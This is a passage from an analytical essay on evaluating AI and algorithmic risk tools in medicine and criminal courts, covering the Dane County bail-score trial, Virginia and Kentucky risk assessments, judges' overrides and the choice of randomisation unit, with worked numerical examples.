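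For experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely in Norway, but the lower end of the interval would still mean a drop of about 5 percentage points. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest growths, which could be the ones doctors miss first. At one Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, the three-year study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection in the rooms without it.

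A study of US veterans' hospitals comes closer to measuring the effect on an institution. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 randomly selected facilities received AI devices and 97 served as controls. After the devices arrived, the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that had them and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. These figures cover whole facilities, so they include any colonoscopies done there without AI. If unaided performance did decline, the gains from AI outweighed the decline. But the study doesn't show how the doctors would perform if the devices were taken away. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, also notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths.

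Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if the tool is reliable and nearly always available. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only when an institution does not preserve the abilities it would need if the software failed or misled doctors, so they recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately.

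An institution can also lose the capacity to work without the tool, even if all its members keep their skills. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 mammograms, and radiologists double-read them instead. This was easy because half of the women were having their mammograms double-read anyway. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would need about 80% more readings as soon as the software stopped working, and it could not train more radiologists in time.

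## Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin

A court that demands bail from someone who would have caused no trouble doesn't find out about its mistake, whereas a screening programme eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure whether a risk score changes the number of these bail errors, even though nobody can count them directly. They applied it to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found no clear sign that the score improved bail decisions.

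### The hearing and the score

People who are still in jail after an arrest in Dane County go before a judge, officially called a commissioner, usually within about two days. The judge decides only the terms on which they can go free until their case ends. They may be released on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no payment in advance, or on cash bail, which requires them to deposit a set sum first. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen to put up the money.

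*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings of three to seven minutes each, for 20 to 40 people on a typical afternoon. The judge reads the charges and a police officer's sworn account, then hears from a prosecutor and a public defender, who may mention the defendant's job or family in the county.

The risk score is the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). It uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates two risks from 1 to 6, missing a court date and committing a new crime, and flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends either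 a signature bond or cash bail. The trial tested the ratings and the recommendation together, as one printout.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the printout if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it if the digit was odd (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which number came next, so they could not steer a case into either group. The judge was always free to ignore the recommendation.

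### The errors a court cannot see

Ben-Michael and colleagues classify a decision as correct or incorrect based on what the person would do if released on a signature bond. The trial measured reoffending by new arrests, so there are four possibilities, depending on what the judge decides and whether the person would be arrested again if released on a signature bond.

| Decision | Would not reoffend under a signature bond | Would reoffend under a signature bond |
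|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | True negative | False negative |
| Cash bail | False positive (a needless bail order) | True positive |

The court can fill in the first row by waiting to see who is arrested again. The second row stays empty because of the selective labels problem, meaning that the court never observes how the people who got cash bail would have behaved under a signature bond.

The first row can be badly misleading on its own. A judge who demanded cash from almost everyone would look excellent, because very few people with signature bonds would be arrested again, but would also have made hundreds of needless cash bail orders.

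Ben-Michael and colleagues' method does not require the people who were asked for cash to be similar to those who got signature bonds. Researchers would need the two groups to be similar if they filled in the second row by looking at people who got signature bonds. The groups may differ in ways the researchers can't see, because the judge may have demanded cash based on something in the police officer's account that is missing from their data.

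### What random assignment reveals

Suppose 1,000 people come before the court without the score and another 1,000 with it, with these (invented) results:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, reoffended | 140 | 125 |
| Signature bond, did not reoffend | 560 | 555 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

With the score, false negatives fall by 15, but the judge also orders cash bail for 20 more people. The court needs to know how many of these extra orders are unnecessary.

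Let *N* be the number of people in each thousand who would not reoffend if everyone got a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which makes them a true negative, or cash bail, which makes them a false positive. Therefore:

false positives = *N* − true negatives

Without the score there are *N* − 560 false positives, and with it there are *N* − 555. The difference is 5, whatever *N* is. If *N* is 700, needless bail orders rise from 140 to 145, and if *N* is 800, they rise from 240 to 245. In general:

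change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

The right-hand side contains only people with signature bonds, whose behaviour the court can observe. (One line of the published article lacks the minus sign, but the main theorem is correct, as is the same step in the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).)

The court still does not know how many needless bail orders it makes. In this example, the number without the score could be anywhere from 0 to 300. The trial can show only whether the score raises or lowers that number, but that is enough to compare decisions made with and without the score.

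### How much a needless bail order costs

The example leaves the court with 15 fewer false negatives and 5 more false positives. To say whether this is an improvement, it has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues define the risk of a way of deciding as:

risk = share of false negatives + *c* × share of false positives

Here *c* is the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative. The score changes the risk by −0.015 + 0.005*c*, so it lowers the risk only if *c* is below 3, that is, if a needless bail order is less than three times as bad as a false negative.

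If *c* is 1, the risk is the misclassification rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, and the score lowers it by one percentage point. But someone who accepts the same trial results and thinks needless bail is four times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest should reject the score, because with that weighting it raises the risk by 0.005.

Statistics can't determine *c*, and one value will not suit every outcome, since a missed hearing is much less serious than a violent crime. A court that chooses *c* after seeing the results can make many tools look good or bad. The choice matters less when both kinds of error rise or both fall, because the score then harms or helps at any positive value of *c*.

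### What changed when the judge saw the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, using only the first hearing of anyone who came before the court more than once. The researchers knew the recommendation in both arms, and the following counts show how often the judge's decision matched it.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
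| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, score cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each arm, out of 943 cases without the score and 948 with it. The score therefore seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

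The decisions did not clearly become more accurate. Neither the misclassification rate nor the rate of either kind of error changed significantly, overall or separately for men, women, white people and non-white people. The preprint reports the same result for missed court dates and violent crime. The judge also did not clearly get better at recognising which recommendations to override.

We can apply the formula to counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data. Without the score, 22.4% of people got a signature bond and reoffended, and 52.4% got one and did not. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. False negatives therefore fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7. The misclassification rate fell by 1.7 points (the parts sum to 1.8 because of rounding), but the 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise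 of 5.5 points.

Unlike the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, this rough calculation does not adjust for people's characteristics. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but an interval close to this wide is compatible with a benefit that a court would care about, or with a harm.

Part of the uncertainty comes from counting false positives indirectly. By the same rough method, a trial would need about 50,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall in the misclassification rate. If the court could observe its errors directly, 20,000 would be enough.

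Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for kinds of cases where showing the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it only when both risk ratings were fairly high and the person had the flag for violence. Following this rule instead of never showing the score would lower the misclassification rate by only about one percentage point.

### The score without the judge

No one in the trial got a decision from the score alone, but the researchers know what it recommended in each case, so they can partly work out how well it would have done on its own. Replacing the judge with the score would change only the decisions on which the two disagree.

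In 195 of the 943 cases decided without the score, the judge gave a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, so the court learned how these people behaved. If 65 of them reoffended and 130 did not (the split is invented), following the score alone would have avoided 65 false negatives and added 130 false positives.

In another 89 cases, the judge demanded cash where the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows whether these people would have reoffended if released on one. In the best case for the score, none of them would have, so it would have avoided 89 false positives. The score would then have 65 fewer false negatives than the judge and 41 more false positives. The judge is therefore certainly better if *c* is above 65/41, or about 1.6. Below that, whether the judge or the score is better depends on how many of the 89 would have reoffended.

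Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range of possible answers by using both arms of the trial, and allow for sampling error. For new crimes, they find that human decisions are preferable to the score alone when a false positive is treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. They tried values of *c* from 0.01 to 100, and the score alone was never clearly better.

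The main reason is that the score was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge required it for about 25%. The score alone would therefore have produced significantly more false positives. But the article's summary that the score classifies people worse than the judge is somewhat too strong. If a court considers false positives and false negatives equally bad, the results for new crimes don't clearly show which is worse, the score or the judge.

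The threshold also depends on the outcome. In the preprint, it is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. Only about 5% of people were arrested again for a violent crime, so nearly every additional bail order is needless if the aim is to prevent violence.

The same method can test a tool that did not exist during the trial, because it only needs the tool's recommendation for each old case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 the facts that go into the score and asked it to choose between a signature bond and cash bail. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's and would have led to many more needless bail orders. Llama 3 is now several generations old, and the researchers gave it neither the police officer's account nor the lawyers' arguments, so this result is a poor guide to current models. A court could run a newer model on the same cases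 without a new trial, although the answer would be vague if the model often recommended signature bonds where the judge had demanded cash.

### Other ways the score could affect behaviour

The calculation assumes that showing the score affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. If it affects their behaviour in another way, *N* is no longer the same in both arms. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the trial's design guarantees their assumptions, but the county's procedures give some reason to doubt this.

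When people are released before trial, the pretrial services office may supervise them through phone calls and meetings. Greiner and colleagues report that judges rarely set the level of supervision. The office used the level on the printout in cases with the score, and its own judgment in the others. The score could therefore have changed how closely the office supervised someone even when it didn't change the bail decision.

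Suppose this supervision stopped 10 people in every 1,000 from reoffending under their signature bonds, and the judge's decisions did not change. False negatives would fall by 10 and true negatives would rise by 10. The formula would then show 10 fewer needless bail orders, even though the court had made the same orders as before. Supervision could also have made people more likely to be arrested again, for instance because someone was watching them, and the formula would then show more needless bail orders.

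Defendants could also learn about the score. In one hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported on, the judge called the case close and said in front of the defendant, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Such remarks probably don't often change what defendants do months later, so supervision seems the greater concern.

Another assumption is that there is no spillover, meaning that showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in others. Using only each person's first hearing keeps anyone from appearing in both arms, and Imai and colleagues report evidence consistent with the assumption. But the same judges heard cases with and without the score, often on the same afternoon. A judge who learned from the printouts to pay more attention to missed court dates might do so in every case. As with the clinicians in Kenya, the two arms would become more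 alike, and the trial would understate the score's effect. Such slow learning is hard to detect because it changes both arms together.

### When a correct bail order prevents nothing

Under this method, a cash bail order is correct if the person would reoffend under a signature bond, even if they would also reoffend after paying bail. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 23% of people with cash bail were arrested again, compared with 29% of those with signature bonds.

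Imai and colleagues divide people into three groups. Safe people would not reoffend whether or not the judge required cash bail, risky people would reoffend either way, and preventable cases would reoffend only without cash bail. The judge's decision affects whether there is a new crime only in the third group. To estimate how the score affected each group, the researchers had to assume that the judge used no relevant information missing from their data. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption by looking only at behaviour under a signature bond, which they acknowledge is an important limitation.

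The difference greatly changes the cost ratio at which the score is worth using. In the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) estimate that only about 5% of people respond to bail in this way. If about 30% would reoffend under a signature bond, about one in six of those people responds to bail. In the invented example, the score led to 20 more bail orders, of which 15 were correct. At that rate, the 15 correct orders prevent two or three new crimes, and the other 17 or 18 of the 20 orders achieve nothing. The score is then worth using only if a useless order is less than about a seventh as bad as a new crime. The limit was three times as bad under the method's own definition of an error, which counts all 15 orders as correct.

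Judging bail decisions by new crimes, as the published article does, also raises a legal difficulty. Greiner and colleagues quote a Wisconsin statute under which the amount of bail may only be what is "necessary to assure the appearance of the defendant" in court. In practice, judges deciding whether to demand cash thought mainly about missed hearings. A judge who followed the law closely could therefore make many "errors" by the article's measure. The preprint's results for missed court dates are a fairer test, and they show no significant improvement either.

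### From decisions to the court

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial and presented their results as an illustration of the method. The final report covers all 30 months. It compared what happened in the two arms instead of repeating their calculation, and that comparison is closer to measuring an institutional outcome.

Danser and colleagues found that the score changed judges' decisions. Among people rated 5 for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of all people in the arm with the score were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other arm. The arms also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

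The report's conclusion that the score "simply had no effect" goes a little too far. If the full trial had about 4,700 cases, as the 40% figure implies, the interval for new arrests runs from about 1.5 points fewer to 3.5 points more. The results do make a large benefit unlikely. Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the score predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and bail itself rarely changed what people did. If the second is right, even a perfect score could have changed the outcome for only about one person in twenty.

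A measure of correct decisions also misses some things that a court might value. Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied clearly less when judges had the score. This could mean that the court treated like cases more alike, or that judges paid less attention to individual circumstances. The misclassification rate does not show which explanation is right, and it does not measure variation between judges. It also excludes any benefit from the county's text message reminders of court dates, which could reduce missed hearings without changing bail decisions.

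The trial assigned individual cases within one court, so it also can't show how the court would perform if judges saw the score in every case or in none. The county announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that from January 2020 it would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody, and the trial's final report came out four years later.

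## Courts in which many judges use a risk score

Unlike the Dane County trial, studies in Virginia and Kentucky can show what happens when all the judges in a court system start using a score, because researchers could compare statewide sentences, releases and new offences before and after a change in the rules. A 2018 simulation had suggested that an algorithm deciding on pretrial detention by itself could cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population, but judges in Virginia and Kentucky still made the final decisions.

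### Statewide totals in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and the state's sentencing commission built a risk score to select them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened after courts across the state began using the score in July 2002.

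The score covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, employment, criminal record and other factors. If the total is below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation.

People just below the cutoff are much like people just above it, except that their box is ticked. In the working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up and received sentences about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the tick. But this comparison can't show whether Virginia locked up fewer people overall, because judges may have become harsher towards everyone without a tick.

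To estimate the total effect, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among people eligible for the score − change among people not eligible

If the share sent to jail fell by 2 points among eligible people and by 3 points among everyone else, the estimated effect of the score would be a rise of 1 point. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed sentencing equally for all defendants, but not of anything that affected only the eligible group. The next table uses estimates and standard errors from the *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023), which cover 64,675 cases from the two years before the change and the two years after.

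| Statewide measure | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Length of sentence | +4% | 0% to 9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to 1.9 |

The legislature wanted a large fall in incarceration, and these results make even a fall of one point unlikely. Judges gave more alternative punishments to people with a tick and fewer to people without one, so the score changed who went to jail but not how many. If the score had picked out the more dangerous people for jail, crime should have fallen even with the same number of people jailed, but the data show no clear sign that it did.

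One reason may be that the score predicts poorly. Given one person who was convicted again and one who was not, the score ranks the first as riskier 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, but it reached only 59.1%. They point out that the people in this group had committed similar offences, which makes them hard to tell apart.

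Judges also paid less attention to the score over time. The working paper measured the jump in sentences at the cutoff for each two-year period. The jump was largest in the first period, and in most later periods it could have been zero. The share of low-risk people who received the recommended alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The statewide estimates come from the first two years, so the effect on later sentences was probably even smaller.

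Kentucky had a similar experience at the bail stage. A 2011 law made judges consider a risk score, and The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases and found, according to the abstract printed in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), that the law clearly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small rise in the number of people released. The changes also faded as judges returned to their old habits, and defendants missed more hearings and committed more crime before trial. A researcher who looked only at bail orders from the first few months would have reported a much bigger success.

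### If Virginia's judges had always complied

Judges in Virginia followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment, which may be why the score failed. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance. According to the abstract of their 2024 article, it would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

The size of both effects depends on how compliance is defined. A low-risk person whom the guidelines would send to prison might get probation or a shorter jail term, since Virginia counts either as an alternative. The simulation must also include an assumed sentence for high-risk people, because the score makes no recommendation about them. The appendix gives results for four combinations of these assumptions. The last three columns show the percentage-point change in the share of people sent to jail or prison.

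| Low-risk people facing prison | High-risk people | Everyone eligible | Under 23, relative to older people | Black people, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jail | Actual sentence | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| 12 months in jail | Actual sentence | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| 12 months in jail | Average for their score and guideline | +5 | +11 | −2 |
| No jail | Average for their score and guideline | −7 | +16 | +1 |

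Incarceration rises in the third row, but this is probably an artefact of using averages. If judges jail most people with a certain score and spare a few, the average sentence is above zero, so the simulation counts all of them as jailed. Even without that row, the predicted fall in incarceration ranges from 7 to 19 points, so a court that wanted to copy the policy would have to choose among very different versions of it.

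The result for young people is much more stable. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison add 9. When judges used their discretion, the incarceration rate for people under 23 rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older people. It would have risen by 8 to 16 percentage points if judges had fully complied with the score.

None of the differences by race in the table is clearly distinguishable from zero, though in the version in the first row, Black defendants' sentences would have become about 18% longer relative to others'. Actual sentencing showed no clear statewide change by race. But in the working paper, among the judges who seemed to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often made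 exceptions for white defendants with high scores.

The simulations do not include crime because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if they had been free, and Stevenson and Doleac considered any guess too speculative.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

A risk score is a prediction, while a recommendation also includes someone's view of how much risk is acceptable. Courts usually introduce both together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. But Kentucky's judges had been able to hear a defendant's risk level for years before the 2011 law added a recommendation.

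*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the two. Court staff gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

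Under the law, a risk score of 13 came with a recommendation for release, but a score of 14 did not. After the law, people just below this cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than people just above it. Some of that gap came from the labels "moderate" and "high", which judges had also heard before the law. The gap before the law was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have added 6.2. That is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of people with a score of 14 who were released without money bail.

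But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously skipped. Albright estimated how often judges had skipped it from the gap at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. That gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%.

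This range does not include the uncertainty in the underlying estimates, which is considerable because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the level in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having no effect. A separate check provides stronger evidence of an effect. For people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, the label "low risk" gave judges no new information, yet these defendants' chance of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

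### Who takes the blame

Why would a recommendation change a decision if the judge already knew the risk? Albright's explanation is that it lowers the cost of being wrong. In a simple model, the judge demands money bail if

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance the person stays in jail × cost of jailing them

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being arrested again, and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail. If the judge rates the blame at 10 and the harm of jailing someone at 3, the expected blame from release is 2 and the expected harm from requiring bail is 1.5, so the judge requires bail. If the judge can point to a recommendation from the legislature, the blame may shrink to 6. The expected blame is then 1.2, so the judge releases the defendant without bail, although the predicted risk is still 20%.

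The Kentucky data fit this model and are evidence against the idea that recommendations matter only as information, but they do not show that blame explains the judges' decisions. Judges may have deferred to the legislature's view of what bail is for, or wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, and includes New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and medical professionals who feared liability if they went against an algorithm.

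Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Yet in the working paper, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have helped judges justify leniency. If so, a tool designed to make sentences harsher can make them more lenient. People with high scores did get longer sentences, so officials who checked only for that would miss this effect.

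Politics can also push judges away from a recommendation. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that the pressure judges face in winning and keeping their posts hinders bail reform. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which studies how judges' concern for their own legitimacy affects their use of scores, notes that scores can misrepresent risk and so damage the standing of officials who rely on them.

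The decision-maker's independence also seems to matter. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, US immigration officers almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, which suggests they may have lacked the freedom to do so. Judges elsewhere have overridden many such recommendations. The same tool could therefore be advice in one institution and close to a rule in another.

All these courts used simple checklists. If a language model wrote out reasons for its recommendation, a judge might find it easier to defend following the recommendation, or might find more to object to. Evidence about checklists can't show which would happen.

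### How good the overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges' overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce. It uses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the US east coast between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

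Comparing how many released defendants got into trouble would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, they ask how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the court released the 83% with the lowest scores:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

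The measure is zero for a judge who ranks defendants' risk in the same order as the algorithm but uses a different cutoff. It is positive if her ranking is worse than the algorithm's and negative if it is better.

Some people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers could not observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. This is the selective labels problem. To get around it, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the people below a certain score see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if the court released the whole group. A judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm and a misconduct rate of 16% would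 be 2 points worse than the algorithm.

The method depends on extending that line correctly, but the line did not have to go far because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Several other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without random assignment, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

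The better judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more lenient or experienced. Both groups used the information in the score in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

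### What a court's average conceals

Suppose that 56 of the 62 judges each raise misconduct by 3 points when they override the algorithm, and the other six each lower it by 3. If every judge has the same number of cases, overrides raise the court's misconduct by an average of 2.4 points, as in the city. Banning overrides would lower misconduct by 2.4 points, and letting only the six judges override would lower it by 2.7.

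Now suppose the judges divide evenly, with overrides by 31 of them raising misconduct by 3 points and overrides by the other 31 lowering it by 3. The average effect is zero, so banning overrides would not change the overall misconduct rate. Allowing only the second group to override would lower it by 1.5 points, but the average alone doesn't show this. Courts where the average effect is near zero, as in Virginia, may therefore have more room for improvement than courts where it is clearly harmful.

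Identifying a court's better judges is much harder. Each judge in the city had about 610 cases and released roughly 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone gives each judge's rate a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is more than the average effect of overriding. Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they say their figures for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on. A court that promoted the six judges with the best results would probably promote some who had been lucky.

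Differences between judges can also create unfairness that no single judge is responsible for. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. If the judges who follow lenient recommendations sit mostly in counties where most defendants are white, the statewide gap grows even if each judge treats both groups alike.

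Some overrides happen before a case reaches a judge. In the city, pretrial officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes the personal, professional and organisational pressures that lead such officers to override scores. A study that treats the judge as the only human in the process will attribute some of the officers' decisions to the judge or the algorithm.

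### Why Dane County looked different

The results from Dane County and the city contradict each other less than they seem to. In Dane County, the score alone was never clearly better than the judge, but in the city, the algorithm alone would have done better than nine in ten judges.

The studies differ mainly in what they compared. The Dane County analysis used the score's recommendations unchanged, and the score did badly largely because those recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge, so harshness could not count against it. The Dane County score might rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often. A fairer comparison would have adjusted the score to recommend cash bail only as often as the judge required it.

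The judges also had different information. In Dane County, they decided after hearing from lawyers on both sides. In the city, they usually decided from a printed report before the hearing, which the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who knows little beyond what is in the score has less chance of improving on it.

The tools may also have differed in quality. The city had built its own and tested it on local defendants. Dane County used one developed from national data, and its evaluators suspected that the tool predicted poorly there. And if one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, a court with few judges may by chance have had some of the better ones. The published results can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

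### Mistakes and other aims

Calling an override an error assumes that the judge was trying to do what the algorithm does. That assumption is doubtful in Virginia. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23. They were also more lenient towards women and the unemployed. Stevenson and Doleac used their own prediction model to test whether judges were acting on better information about risk, and found no sign that they were.

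They conclude that judges were showing mercy, and the law gives judges some reason to. Courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes, although the young are also more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* takes its title from this conflict. *Assessing Risk* describes an influential theory in which blame sets the upper limit of a sentence and the risk of reoffending may count only below that limit. A judge who follows this theory will sometimes rightly release a person who would be locked up on the risk score alone.

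Stevenson and Doleac go further and suggest that the same reluctance to jail the young affects bail decisions. If so, earlier studies counted mercy as bad prediction and exaggerated what algorithms could achieve. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law in their city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so mercy is not a permitted reason there. They also found similar results when they analyzed each age group separately, and leniency towards the young can't explain why a judge does badly among people of the same age.

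This deals with age, race and the other characteristics they checked, but not with aims that the data don't record. A judge might release people because they care for a sick parent, which may have nothing to do with risk. If her overrides were measured by misconduct alone, they would look random, as those of most of the city's judges did. Those judges also reacted to unrelated violent crimes and gave weight to race, which suggests that many were making mistakes. In Virginia, where judges may legitimately weigh blame against risk, random-looking overrides would be much weaker evidence of error.

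## Designing a study whose unit is the institution

Virginia and Kentucky changed the rules for all their courts at once, so studies of the statewide effect had to rely on comparisons over time. An experiment can avoid this by assigning the AI at random. Researchers then have to choose whether to randomize individual cases, the people who decide them, or whole institutions.

### Assigning cases, people or institutions

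The Dane County trial assigned cases, so the same judge saw the score for one defendant and not for the next. The Penda trial assigned clinicians instead. Agweyu and colleagues explain that a clinician who switched between working with and without the tool would probably carry over what she had learned from it.

The choice of unit can change the result. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients in a clinic network have a bad outcome without AI. Showing the tool's comments to clinicians prevents 2 bad outcomes per 100 patients for whom the comments are shown. Clinicians who use the tool also learn better habits, which prevent 1 more per 100 among all their patients. But consultations take longer, and the resulting queues cause 4 extra bad outcomes per 100 patients across the clinic if the tool is on for everyone, or 2 if it is on for half.

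| What researchers assign | Bad outcomes without AI | Bad outcomes with AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each clinician's cases | 11 | 9 | 2 fewer |
| Half of the clinicians in each clinic | 12 | 9 | 3 fewer |
| Whole clinics | 10 | 11 | 1 more |

Each estimate is correct, but they measure different effects. Assigning cases measures the effect of seeing advice on a case, but changes in habits and queues affect both arms, so they cancel out of the comparison. Assigning clinicians also captures changes in their habits, but patients in both arms still wait in the same queue, and colleagues may copy one another. Only assigning clinics measures what happens when a clinic adopts the tool. Even then, some effects can cross between arms, for example if patients leave a crowded clinic for one nearby.

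*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of assignment to the group within which people affect one another. Few trials have done so. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of 31 randomised trials, only five of the 27 with ordinary parallel arms assigned groups rather than individuals.

Assigning whole institutions doesn't stop staff in the control arm from using a chatbot of their own. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects people's performance. Their suggestions included restricted laptops and an amnesty after the study for participants who admitted breaking the rules. An institution may prefer to measure such use without restricting it, since it is often choosing between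 an official tool and whatever its staff already use.

### Staggered rollouts

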